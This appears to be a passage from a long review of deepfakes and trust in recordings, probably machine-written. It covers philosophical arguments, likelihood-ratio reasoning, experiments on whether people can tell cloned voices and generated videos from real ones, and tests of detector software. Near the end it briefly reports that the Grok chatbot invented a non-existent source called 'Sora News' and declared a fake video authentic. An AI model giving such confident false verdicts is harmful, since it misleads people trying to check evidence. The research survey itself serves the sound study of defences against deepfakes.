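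Many historical cases support this. William Mumler sold "spirit photographs" made by exposing the same picture more than once. After his trial in 1869, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" When the Paris Commune fell in 1871, Eugène Appert photographed the real streets, posed actors in scenes of execution, replaced their heads with those of Commune members and sold the results as genuine. Film-makers used toy boats to stage naval battles from the Spanish-American War of 1898. Newspapers routinely touched up photographs. Press photography became more honest because photographers, like reporters before them, built a professional identity around accuracy and made "faker" an insult.

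This history undermines the idea that recordings were reliable before AI, but it is less reassuring about the future. The change took decades, and it worked on people who had careers to lose, unlike anonymous fraudsters or hostile governments. Habgood-Coote also pointed out that deepfakes in 2022 were crude and that good ones needed a skilled impersonator and a large collection of images, but neither is true of deepfakes today.

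Rini and Habgood-Coote both think that people who know about deepfakes have to rely on whoever made the video and passed it on, but they disagree about whether this is new. For the couple, that disagreement matters less than whether the people who make and pass on videos can still reach them.

### How much a video should change a belief

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, treats the problem as a matter of degree and argues that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains this with Fallis's example of snakes. Coral snakes are venomous, and their colouring is a good sign of danger where no other snake shares it. But some harmless king snakes look much the same, and the more of them there are, the less the colouring reveals about whether a snake is venomous.

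The same reasoning can be used to calculate how far a video should change someone's mind about a claim. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that the video would appear if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would appear if the claim were false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before the video by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

How much a video proves depends partly on how common convincing fakes are. Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99, and a real event of this kind produces a video half the time. If a convincing fake would appear in one out of 200 cases when nothing had happened, a video is 100 times likelier if the claim is true. Seeing one changes the odds to 100 to 99, or about 50%. If a fake would appear in one case out of four, the same video is only twice as likely if the claim is true, and it changes the odds to 2 to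 99, or about 2%.

Harris argues that the threat depends on how likely a convincing fake is to turn up, which depends on people's motives as well as their tools. Many people might want to fake a video of a politician using a slur, but hardly anyone would fake one of the same politician saying a platitude. The video of the slur is therefore weaker evidence, even though the two are equally easy to make. By the same reasoning, the couple should usually be more suspicious of an evacuation order than of a dull bulletin, unless the adversary wants them to stay calm.

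Some philosophers think the danger is small. In *Deepfakes, shallow epistemic graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) accept that deepfakes may produce more false positives, meaning videos of things that never happened, but argue that the threat may still be negligible. They may be right. If the ratio fell only from 100 to 90, the video would still raise the claim's probability from 1% to about 48%. In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) doubts that deepfakes are well suited to producing believable political misinformation. Both arguments depend on how often convincing fakes reach people, which may not be often while channels are open. But an adversary who controls the channel can bring the ratio down to 1 by showing the same bulletin whether or not there is any gas, so the couple would learn nothing about the leak from watching it.

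Fakes can undermine what someone learns even from a genuine video. Philosophers have long discussed a driver who happens to look at the only real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. The driver correctly believes it is a barn, but only by luck, so many philosophers deny that the driver knows it. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* argues that viewers could end up in a similar position if they could easily have seen a sophisticated deepfake instead. A couple who believed a genuine gas warning by luck would still get away safely, but they would have no reason to trust the next day's bulletin.

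### Three sources or one

People often deal with a doubtful video by looking for a second one. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, was accused of grabbing a reporter's arm. The campaign replied that none of the more than 100 cameras and reporters present had captured it. Journalists then found two videos, from different angles, that showed him doing it. Rini points out that the videos were convincing because people assumed nobody could quickly fake one to order, but that assumption is no longer safe.

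Agreement between sources is useful only if they could have disagreed. Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of being true, and three reports support it, each five times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, all three together are 125 times as likely (5 × 5 × 5) if the claim is true, and its probability rises to about 56%. If one party controls all three, the second and third will match the first whether or not the claim is true. The probability then rises only to about 5%, however many more reports that party produces.

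The couple will rarely know whether the three sources are independent or controlled by one party. Suppose each independent source would report a real leak half the time and a non-existent one a tenth of the time, and that a party controlling all three would make them report together at the same rates. If the couple think there is a 10% chance of such control, the three reports raise the probability of a leak from 1% to only about 13% (author's calculation). Three independent sources would seldom make the same mistake, so if the reports are false, common control is about 11 times as likely as three separate errors. Even a modest suspicion of common control therefore removes most of the value of agreement. One report from a source the suspected party could not have influenced would help more than several from sources it could have.

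The absence of a news report can also be evidence. Habgood-Coote discusses a kind of reasoning that the philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied: "If that were true, I would have heard about it by now." Suppose a rumour leads the couple to think there is a 10% chance of a leak, and the news would report a real leak nine times out of ten. If a bulletin doesn't mention a leak, the probability falls to about 1%. But if someone is suppressing the story, the missing report is not evidence either way, and the probability should stay at 10%.

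### Which replies survive when someone controls the channels

In *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, Harris borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Barry Stroud. A man wakes up locked in a room full of televisions. He can check whether the screens agree, but not whether they show anything real. Harris thinks other people are better off because they can sometimes check for themselves and can otherwise rely on trusted sources. A video from a reputable news organisation is strong evidence, while one that only an anonymous account has posted is weak evidence, however realistic it looks.

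This works when an adversary is only flooding people with fakes. The couple can ignore the clips on social media and open the broadcaster's website, relying on its reputation instead of how the video looks. Professional rules still help, since rival journalists can expose a broadcaster that breaks them.

The same advice can mislead people if the adversary has seized a trusted channel. In *Real Fakes*, Harris argues that a video's appearance on a trusted channel is itself evidence that the video is accurate. But after a takeover, loyal viewers who ignore everything else may be the easiest to fool. More usefully here, Habgood-Coote also suggests that people may not need recordings as a backstop if they can check different people's testimony against each other. If one station in ten is captured, its reports will soon stand out from the others.

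An adversary who controls the network can defeat much of this checking by also faking the other stations and the calls. Signed websites and messages still identify their senders if they get through. Professional rules offer little protection because they rely on the threat of exposure, and the adversary can block or rewrite reports that would expose the fakes.

Under device control, the couple are in much the same position as Stroud's prisoner whenever they look at a screen, but they can leave the room and talk to neighbours in person, as people did before recordings existed. Rini doubts that societies could easily return to this. Nobody alive has practice in judging public events without recordings, and she fears that people would become too credulous or too paranoid. The problem seems more serious for a disputed election than for a local gas leak, because people still judge their neighbours'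 word every day.

### Keeping the fakes consistent

Stroud's prisoner sees only the screens, but people in a city can also see what is happening outside. To deceive them, an adversary's false report of gas from the west has to be consistent with the wind, the traffic on the north road and the account of anyone who has just come home from the plant.

An adversary can avoid contradictions between its fakes by showing everyone the same one, but then anyone who knows it is false can challenge it publicly. Personalised fakes are harder to challenge. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, points out that people in different groups may not see the same claims, so a correction may miss those who need it. But the adversary then has the same problem as the censor Franks imagined, because people may compare what they were shown.

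A group of *n* people has n(n−1)/2 pairs who could do so. That makes 6 pairs in a family of four, 435 in a street of 30 people and 499,500 in a village of 1,000 (author's calculation). If each pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a contradiction that evening, people in the street would probably find none and the villagers about 50.

These figures probably overstate the adversary's difficulty. Most pairs of villagers will not speak that evening, and an adversary who controls the network can alter the calls of those who do. Honest people also contradict each other. Rini notes that the thousands of witnesses to President Kennedy's assassination disagreed about where the shots had come from. A mistake by the adversary might therefore look like ordinary confusion. An AI system could also keep track of far more versions of a story than human staff could.

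The adversary cannot change what is outside the window, however much computing power it has. Its lies are least likely to be exposed when they concern distant events or only need to last a few hours. It could probably keep people believing in a fictional coup in a distant country for some time, but it could not convince them that their own street was under water. The gas leak falls in between. The couple may not be able to see gas, and any neighbours they see driving away may only have watched the same bulletin.

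### Whether to stop believing digital evidence

Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, argues that as synthetic media become common and hard to recognise, societies may rationally begin to discount digital evidence altogether. He calls this the *Generative AI Paradox*. He is less concerned about single fakes than about whole invented situations, in which false people, documents and conversations support each other and are hard to disprove using only the material they contain. He expects this to impose an "epistemic tax", or extra work for anyone who needs to establish what happened.

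Ferrara predicts that people will rely more on authenticated channels, corrections will take longer and reach more fragmented audiences, institutions will spend more on checking, and more people will dismiss real evidence as fake. Researchers could test all four predictions, but Ferrara does not measure them. He chose his cases, which date from 2023 to 2025, to illustrate different kinds of harm. In some, employees used AI to make fake expense receipts, and companies began checking receipts with software and against other information instead of just glancing at them. That is a sensible response to forged receipts, and it does not require rejecting all digital evidence.

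Seger (2023) argues in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* that as societies face greater risks, they need more reliable ways of forming shared beliefs in order to respond. A level of confusion that was once tolerable could then become dangerous, even if trust does not get worse.

It is rational to trust a recording less when fakes of its kind become more likely, but not to treat all recordings as worthless. A video whose likelihood ratio has fallen from 100 to 2 is still evidence, though weak, and a recording signed by its source may be much stronger. Someone who dismisses both ignores that difference, which helps an adversary who only wants to confuse people.

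A small change in probability can also change what the couple should do. Suppose evacuating would waste their evening, and staying at home in a real leak would be 100 times as bad. They should then leave if they think the chance of a leak is above 1%, so a video that raises their estimate from 1% to 2% is reason enough to go. But this assumes the north road is safe. If someone forged the warning to get people onto that road, leaving could be more dangerous than staying.

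It can make sense for one viewer to dismiss a video of a minister taking a bribe and save the trouble of checking it. But if most viewers do the same, ministers have less reason to fear cameras, and the backstop that Rini describes weakens. Ferrara recommends that institutions stop trusting things because they look authentic and rely instead on procedures that others can check. He warns that this could disadvantage people without lawyers, specialist tools or verified identities. Rini has a similar concern about people whom others are least inclined to believe. She notes that smartphone videos have helped Black Americans confront a disbelieving public with evidence of police brutality. If viewers treat such a video as just another person's word, these witnesses lose more than people whom the public already believes.

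## Experiments on whether people can tell real voices and videos from fabricated ones

A fake call or bulletin does the most damage when people cannot tell it from a real one. If people could reliably recognize a cloned voice, it would hardly matter how many clones an adversary made. Researchers have tested this ability many times since 2020, mostly by playing short clips to volunteers online.

### What the experiments measure

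In the most common design, a volunteer hears or watches one clip at a time and says whether it is real or AI-generated. Usually half the clips are fake, so a volunteer who guesses will be right about 50% of the time, which researchers call the chance level. In a same-speaker design, the volunteer hears two clips and says whether the same person is speaking in both. This is closer to the task parents face when they answer the phone and wonder whether the caller is their daughter.

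An overall accuracy score can mislead because it combines how often people catch fakes with how often they reject real recordings. If half the clips are fake, a volunteer who calls every clip fake scores 50%, the same as one who believes every clip. Mai, Bray and colleagues reported the two counts separately in *Warning* (2023). In one part of their experiment, listeners made 5,120 judgments of single clips of an English or a Mandarin speaker. They caught 1,841 of the 2,522 fakes (73%) but also rejected 837 of the 2,598 real clips (32%), for an overall accuracy of 70%.

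Wrongly rejecting real recordings matters more outside the laboratory, where most calls are real. Suppose a family gets 1,000 calls that appear to come from relatives, and ten are fake. If they judged the calls as Mai's listeners judged recordings, they would catch about seven of the fakes and reject about 319 of the 990 real calls (author's calculation).

Psychologists use two measures to separate ability from suspicion. *D-prime* (d′) measures how well people tell the two kinds of clip apart. It is calculated as

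d′ = z(share of fakes caught) − z(share of real clips rejected),

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For Mai's listeners this gives 0.61 − (−0.46), or about 1.07 (author's calculation). A d′ of 0 means no ability at all. A person with a d′ of 1 and no leaning towards either answer would be right about 69% of the time, and with a d′ of 2 about 84%. The second measure, the *criterion*, shows which answer people lean towards when they are unsure.

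By the same counts, Mai's listeners accepted 68% of the real clips and 27% of the fakes as real, so they were about 2.5 times as likely to accept a real clip as a fake one (the likelihood ratio). Sounding real is evidence that a voice is real, but it should not settle the matter for a parent who already has some reason to doubt a call.

### Strangers' voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used both designs. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with software from ElevenLabs, using only two short recordings for each clone. A magician had used the company's tools to fake a call from President Biden to New Hampshire voters in January 2024.

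In the same-speaker test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words, and nobody told them that some voices might be synthetic. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the typical listener answered "same person" every time. When one clip was a clone of the other speaker's voice, listeners gave that answer about 80% of the time. They typically matched two different people with similar voices only 11% of the time, so they were not simply answering "same person" to every pair.

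Another 300 listeners heard clips one at a time and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, a d′ of about 0.7 (author's calculation). About a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

Many of the cues listeners relied on did not help them. Listeners often mentioned background noise, but the researchers found no effect of noise on accuracy. The weakest listeners relied on breathing as much as on inflection, while the strongest relied more on the pace of speech. In the same-speaker test, the strongest listeners also paid more attention to accent, which fits what Sun and colleagues found, that voice software often handles accents poorly.

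Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that listeners could barely tell cloned voices from real ones. They cloned the voices of 40 speakers from about four minutes of speech each, then played one sentence from every speaker and every clone to 50 British listeners. The listeners judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 0.10, which was not statistically different from zero. In a second experiment with new listeners, the percentages judged human were 72% and 70%.

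One likely reason for the lower result is that Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the recordings, real and cloned. They did this to test clones without obvious faults, but it also removed some of the cues that a speaker is real. In Barrington's experiment, the six recordings that every listener judged correctly were all real, and they contained ums, mouth clicks and background noise.

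Lavan's experiments also show that good fakes can damage trust in real voices. Another group of 50 listeners heard the same 40 real recordings mixed with AI voices that imitated nobody in particular. They called 81% of the real voices human, compared with 62% among listeners who heard the recordings mixed with voice clones.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether listeners could tell human voices from AI voices in scam calls. The researchers wrote four openings for the calls, about bank fraud, tax, a lottery and a prize. Every script included the same "ums". Two American men and two commercial AI voices read them, once calmly and once urgently. The 22 listeners were right 37.5% of the time. Most of them mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

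The study used only 22 listeners and four voices, so it cannot show that people in general do worse than chance. The AI voices were also stock voices rather than clones, so the study does not test whether software could imitate a specific person, such as a listener's daughter. It reports a d′ (a measure of how well listeners tell the two kinds of voice apart) near zero, which fits poorly with 37.5% accuracy, because people with no ability should score about 50%. A score that far below chance suggests that the listeners heard a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The two people paid to read the scam script may well have sounded less natural than the software.

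Accuracy in these experiments ranges from near guessing to moderate skill, and much of the variation comes from how the tests were designed. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), a large share of earlier experiments on voice clones found accuracy between 60% and 80%, but some found only 50% to 60%, depending on the language of the clip and the listener's nationality.

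### Voices people know

The couple have heard their daughter tired, ill, bored and angry, so they might be better than strangers at telling her real voice from a fake. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) found that listeners' brain responses differed more between recordings of someone they knew personally than between recordings of a stranger or of a voice learned in the laboratory. This suggests that people have a more detailed impression of a familiar voice. But a parent who knows how much their daughter's voice varies may also find it easier to excuse a sentence that sounds odd.

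In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people and 47 strangers then rated how trustworthy, attractive, competent and dominant the recordings and clones sounded. Strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the real recordings. Listeners who knew the speaker rated the clones the same as or lower than the real recordings for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, and they gave higher ratings to clones that they thought sounded more like the person.

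Friends therefore seem to hear something that strangers miss. However, Rosi and colleagues asked listeners to give impressions of character, not to pick out the fakes. If a daughter sounds slightly less competent than usual, the voice might be a clone, or she might be frightened at a police roadblock.

Most tests that did ask people to pick out fakes have used celebrities. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025), presented at the European acoustics conference Forum Acusticum, describes one such test. In it, 28 Spanish listeners heard real and cloned clips of Spanish celebrities in interviews and said whether they knew each voice. They correctly judged whether clips were real or cloned 76.7% of the time for voices they knew and 73.9% for voices they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

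The experiment is weak evidence that familiarity makes no difference. The listeners made at most 560 judgements of Spanish interview clips, so it could easily have missed a benefit of several percentage points. But it would probably have detected a benefit as large as that in an earlier survey the paper cites, where 200 people were right about 50% of the time for unfamiliar voices and 80% for familiar ones.

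Familiarity with a speaker might even make fakes harder to detect. In CREST's *synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime*, Hope McVean of Lancaster University describes preliminary results from 120 people. They identified 63% of AI clips imitating Donald Trump but about 73% of those imitating Linus Sebastian, who has a smaller following. With only one speaker of each kind, the gap could simply mean that the Trump clone was better. But one listener thought the speaker in a clip sounded like an idiot and concluded that it must be the real Trump, which shows how someone can judge a voice by whether it says what they expect. Parents may judge a cloned voice the same way, since they expect a daughter in trouble to cry.

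Two studies from late 2026 add a little evidence on familiar voices. *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people responded faster to familiar voices than to strangers' and gave them lower similarity ratings, perhaps because they heard differences more precisely. *VIPBench* (2026) is far larger, with 124,876 same-speaker judgements from 1,290 listeners. It counts a voice as familiar if the listener picks the speaker's name from a list of four names and an "I don't know" option. Listeners can pass that test by guessing, and even a correct answer may mean only that they have heard the person on television.

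An informal test by a journalist gives reason to distrust a feeling of recognition. In Understanding AI's *I cloned my voice with AI and my mother couldn’t tell*, his mother could not tell his voice from the clone, and people who did not know him well were right 54% of the time about which paragraphs he had really read. A friend from graduate school, who had not seen him for years, was wrong about 11 of 12 paragraphs, and a former employee was wrong about 10. Mistakes this consistent suggest that both could tell the two voices apart but thought the clone was the real one.

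These experiments don't settle whether knowing a person well protects against a clone. It probably helps people notice that something is different, especially if they can compare the clone with a real recording. Only the journalist's informal test on his mother asked a parent to tell their own child's voice from a clone. McVean planned to study family and friends next. Until someone tests this with current software, the couple have little reason to rely on being able to hear the difference.

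### Video

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half real and half AI-generated. Overall accuracy was 60%, but it depended heavily on how the researchers had made the fakes. Viewers identified 79% of the fakes animated from a still image, 49% of those that extended a real video beyond the edges of the frame, and 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 generated from a written description. They correctly judged 64% of the real clips to be real.

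The 43% figure comes from only six clips, and a different model made each kind of fake, so it is unclear whether the method or the model mattered more. The researchers also chose the best of several attempts for each clip, as a forger would. Viewers called 57% of the fakes and 36% of the real clips AI-generated, so they answered "real" slightly more than half the time (author's calculation). These averages do not support the paper's conclusion that viewers tend to suspect AI. Among the real clips, viewers were most suspicious of nature footage, which they called AI-generated about half the time.

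Later experiments with newer generators have found somewhat higher accuracy. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched five-second clips, some real and some generated by Veo 3.1. The viewers correctly judged whether a clip was real 66.4% of the time, and 70.8% of the time for clips of simple physical events, such as someone lowering a lit match into water.

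Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) followed up with *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, which used only clips of physical events and showed each one twice. Accuracy rose to 78.4%. Eye movements suggest how the second viewing helped. In one fake clip, a dispenser pours grapefruit juice into a glass. On the first viewing, people mostly watched the stream of juice. On the second, they looked at the level in the glass, which never rose. The two experiments used different people and partly different clips, so the second viewing may not explain the whole improvement. Still, people can easily replay a suspicious video on their phone.

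These studies did not test clips of newsreaders or prime ministers. Shi's clips contained no identifiable people, and those of Sarfraz and colleagues showed films, historical scenes and landscapes. The best evidence about leaders is older and comes from *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024). Its five experiments involved 2,215 people and used speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. In one experiment, viewers correctly judged 86% of the real videos to be real. They identified 83% of the deepfakes in which an actor imitated the president's voice, but only 72% of those with a synthetic voice.

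Groh and colleagues also varied what people could see and hear. With only a transcript, people were right 57% of the time. This rose to 64% with silent video, 81% with sound alone and 86% with both. Sound helped much more than video, but fake sound was easier to recognise at the time. The newer experiments used silent clips, so they may understate how well people can judge a complete broadcast. They may also overstate it, since a convincing synthetic voice might reassure viewers who would otherwise notice a fault.

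### Overconfidence and sharing

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge their own ability to tell real videos from fake ones, which matters because people who know they cannot tell can look for another check. In November 2025, 973 American adults each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes. Half the clips were real, and Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney had generated the rest. Viewers correctly identified 61.5% of the fakes and 63.5% of the real clips. Their sensitivity to the difference (d′) was 0.66, where 0 is chance, and they did not favour either answer.

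The researchers separated three kinds of overconfidence. *Overestimation* means expecting a higher score than one gets, *overplacement* means ranking oneself too high among other people, and *overprecision* means being too sure of a particular answer. On average, people overplaced themselves by about 13 percentile points. They expected to score about 62% and got about 62%, so they did not overestimate their scores. Their average certainty was close to their accuracy.

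Some groups misjudged themselves by much more than these averages suggest, in both directions. The lowest-scoring quarter were right 45% of the time but had expected 59%, while the highest-scoring quarter were right 82% of the time but had expected 64%. Luck explains some of this pattern. With only 18 clips in the test, chance would account for more than half of the variation in scores (author's calculation), so the lowest group includes many people of ordinary ability who happened to guess badly. The more reliable finding is that people's confidence hardly varied with their results, so confidence is a poor guide to who is good at this task.

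A person's confidence may be more useful for comparing their own answers with each other. López-Jareño's Spanish listeners were more often right when they felt sure, but not for clips in Japanese, which almost none of them spoke. Bhatti's listeners, however, were often fairly confident when they were wrong. The couple might reasonably give some weight to a strong impression of a voice in their own language, without acting on it alone.

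Xue and colleagues also asked people how likely they would be to send each clip to family or friends. The average rating was 2.4 on a seven-point scale. People who were too sure of their answers were more willing to share, and one standard deviation more of this overprecision was associated with a rating about a third of a point higher. Overprecise people were more willing to share clips they thought were real but less willing to share those they thought were AI-generated.

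This does not show that overconfidence causes sharing, because people gave all these answers about the same clips in the same sitting. The clips also showed harmless everyday scenes, such as health and entertainment, so the link may not hold for emergencies. If it does, the relative who forwards a clip of a flood evacuation to the family group would tend to be the one who is surest of it, and the others may take that certainty as a reason to believe it.

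### How the results have changed

The experiments used different clips and different people, so a trend line through their scores would be misleading. The table shows separately how often people took fabricated clips for real and real clips for fabricated. The last column gives the likelihood ratio (author's calculation), which is how many times more likely people were to judge a clip real when it was real than when it was fabricated. A ratio of 1 would mean that their impression that a clip was real gave no evidence that it was.

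| Experiment | What people judged | Fakes caught | Real items accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues | Synthetic speech, one speaker per language | 73% | 68% | 2.5 |
| Groh and colleagues | Presidents on video with synthetic voices | 72% | 86% | 3.1 |
| Barrington and colleagues | Clones of 220 speakers | 61% | 67% | 1.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues | Clones, with breaths and hesitations removed | 42% | 62% | 1.1 |
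| Sarfraz and colleagues | Silent video made from text | 43% | 64% | 1.1 |
| Xue and colleagues | Silent video of everyday scenes | 62% | 63% | 1.6 |

The two oldest experiments have the highest ratios. This is consistent with fakes having improved, but Groh's viewers also had the advantage of being familiar with both presidents and hearing them speak.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller, 2026) provides a better comparison over time. It compares 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people on 138 speech systems with results from 2021. The share of fakes that people caught barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but the share of real recordings they accepted as real fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The hardest fakes to catch came from commercial systems and systems built like language models. People caught between 61% and 66% of these.

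The figures suggest that people have become both more suspicious of real speech and worse at hearing the faults in synthetic speech, although Müller concludes that only their suspicion has changed. If that were so, they would have rejected more clips of every kind and caught about 80% of the fakes (author's calculation). They caught no more than before, so the extra suspicion seems to have offset improvements in the fakes while leading people to reject more real speech. Their ability to tell real speech from fake, measured as d′, fell from about 1.2 to 0.9.

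General warnings about deepfakes may therefore have made the couple less likely to believe a real call from their daughter, without making them better at detecting a fake one. Training has not helped much either. Mai and colleagues played examples of fake speech to half their listeners beforehand, and those listeners did only slightly better.

### Warnings, short clips and silence

Almost all these volunteers knew that some clips were fake, which the couple would not know when the phone rang. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) describes a small experiment in which women chatted by text with either a person or an AI. Those who knew that their partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. That experiment had no voices or pictures, but Shi's eye-tracking shows that a warning also changes how people watch videos. In one AI-generated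 clip, a balloon bursts while one stick turns into two elsewhere. People watching normally looked mostly at the balloon, while those searching for AI spent more time on the sticks.

The volunteers were also calm and had nothing else to do. Barrington and colleagues point out that people who are not concentrating on a voice are probably easier to fool. Phone lines make fakes harder to detect by removing some of the detail in a voice, whereas most of these clips were clean, full-quality recordings. The tests' artificial mix of real and fabricated clips may matter less than it seems. When Groh and colleagues changed the share of fabricated speeches from 20% to 80%, it had no significant effect on how well people told real speeches from fabricated ones.

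Barrington's clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners judged longer and unscripted ones more accurately. In a small follow-up with 30 people, typical accuracy was 57% for speech read from a script and 77% for unscripted answers, but the researchers could not separate the effect of spontaneity from that of length. When listeners had to decide whether two voices belonged to the same person, however, longer clips made them more likely to say yes. Keeping a caller talking might therefore help a parent detect a cloned voice, or it might make the parent more likely to believe it.

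Barrington and colleagues suggest asking the caller open-ended questions, but the volunteers in these experiments could not ask any. The voice clones in their study repeated what the real speakers had said in recordings, so even the unscripted answers were the real speakers' words. An impostor posing as someone's daughter on a live call would have to invent her answers, such as what she ate for lunch or who was in the car with her. Only experiments with live calls can measure how often a parent would notice a wrong answer, and how often a frightened parent would think to ask.

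## Tests of detection software, watermarks and signed recordings

Software can measure details of a recording that people cannot see or hear, so it might spot fakes more reliably than the volunteers, who often did little better than guessing. *Detectors* search a finished recording for traces of AI. AI companies can also hide a signal, called a *watermark*, in their generators' output. Cameras and newsrooms can instead *sign* real recordings by attaching proof of origin.

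### Detectors and forwarded videos

Most tests of detectors use clean files straight from a generator, but people usually see a doubtful clip after others have uploaded, downloaded and forwarded it. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 video detectors under those conditions. They gathered 10,000 clips, about 70% of them made or altered by AI. More than half the source footage came from YouTube videos of crime, disasters, war and surveillance. In some fakes, a generator had animated a single frame of real video. In others, it had replaced a person, changed the lighting or extended a real clip.

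The researchers then compressed every clip between one and 20 times, using settings they had measured on real uploads to Instagram, TikTok, WhatsApp, X and two Chinese platforms. They also removed metadata that could have revealed the answer.

A detector gives each clip a suspicion score, and its operator chooses the threshold above which a clip counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real clips. To compare the 18 detectors fairly, Liu and colleagues set each one's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of the real clips. The best detector, WaveRep, caught 14.1% of the fakes. Sixteen of the detectors caught 4% or less, compared with the 1% that random scores would have caught.

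The table shows how four of the detectors did at the thresholds their developers chose, and how human viewers did on a small sample of the clips.

| | Fakes caught | Real clips accepted | Fakes caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | 11.9% | 99.5% | 14.1% |
| Skyra-RL | 27.5% | 97.5% | 11.4% |
| D3 | 73.9% | 56.1% | 1.3% |
| MM-Det | 95.6% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Human viewers | 44.5% | 66.9% | not measured |

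D3 caught three quarters of the fakes but also flagged 44% of the real clips. MM-Det called nearly everything fake. The 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists on the human panel were right 54.7% of the time. Twelve of their 22 clips were fake, so calling every clip fake would have scored 54.5%. The specialists did slightly worse than the students, but the difference means little with so few specialists and clips.

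Some of the errors matter in an emergency. Detectors that reason about what a scene shows missed more fakes when the clip showed war, crime or disaster, probably because real footage of such events is also blurred and chaotic. Detectors that track movement between frames wrongly flagged real phone footage much more often when the camera kept refocusing or the picture was grainy. A neighbour's video of a gas cloud might well have both faults.

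*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) found that detectors built on language models that can also process video caught 70.5% of fakes made from a written description, but only 42.7% of those that started from one real frame and 28.3% of those with real first and last frames. An adversary could take the real frames it needs from a recent news broadcast.

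Liu and colleagues tested only detectors with publicly available code, and private ones may be better. Microsoft researchers speculate in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) that the company's detectors could be about 95% accurate on images and videos from familiar generators, provided nobody has tampered with the files to fool them. A determined adversary would use an unfamiliar generator and tamper with the files. The researchers reduced the success rate of one kind of tampering from 41% to 2% by training a detector on examples of it, but they expect this to stop only less sophisticated attackers.

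### Why compression erases the traces

Many generators work on a small version of each frame and then enlarge it, which leaves faint, regular patterns in the fine detail. Liu and colleagues found such patterns scattered over smooth areas, such as sky and smoke, in a generated clip. Viewers cannot see these patterns, but WaveRep and similar detectors depend on them.

Video compression discards this kind of detail. Compression software divides each frame into blocks and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It saves space by rounding the strength of each pattern, and it rounds the fine patterns most because viewers barely notice the loss. If it rounds to the nearest ten, an edge with a strength of 47 becomes 50, while a generator's trace with a strength of 3 becomes 0 and can't be recovered from the compressed file. Compression also adds its own block patterns to both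 real and fake clips, which makes them harder for a detector to tell apart.

The researchers measured the effect by compressing the same clips repeatedly. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing scores 0.5. WaveRep scored 0.93 before any compression and close to 0.5 after five rounds. D3, which tracks movement instead of fine detail, stayed at about 0.69 throughout.

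Four in ten of the benchmark's clips were compressed only once. If WaveRep did no better than chance on the rest, it must have caught about a third of the fakes among the clips compressed once (author's calculation). A detector might therefore be somewhat useful to the first person who receives a clip, but almost useless to a family group that receives it the fifth time it is forwarded.

### What a flag is worth

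If fakes are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate will flag mostly real videos. In a set of 10,000 videos that includes 100 fakes, WaveRep, set to wrongly flag 1% of real videos, would catch about 14 of the fakes and flag about 99 of the 9,900 real videos. If a platform deleted every flagged video, only about 12% of the videos it removed would be fake.

The detector would pass 9,887 videos, including the 86 fakes it missed. A video that passed would have a 0.9% chance of being fake, compared with 1% before the check, so a viewer would learn almost nothing from a pass. A detector that was right about 95% of fakes and 95% of real videos would still flag 495 real videos, and only 16% of its flags would be correct (author's calculation).

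A flag is more useful when someone already has a reason for doubt. If the couple thought the prime minister's address had an even chance of being fake, a flag at the 1% setting would raise that probability to about 93%, while a pass would lower it only to about 46% (author's calculation). Young and colleagues warn that people trust better detectors more and so do not question the fakes those detectors miss.

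People are more likely to ask a chatbot whether a video is real than to install a research detector. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The test used videos from Sora, a generator made by OpenAI, which also develops ChatGPT. Another chatbot, Grok, attributed one of the videos to a non-existent programme called "Sora News" and said it was authentic.

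### How a generator hides a watermark

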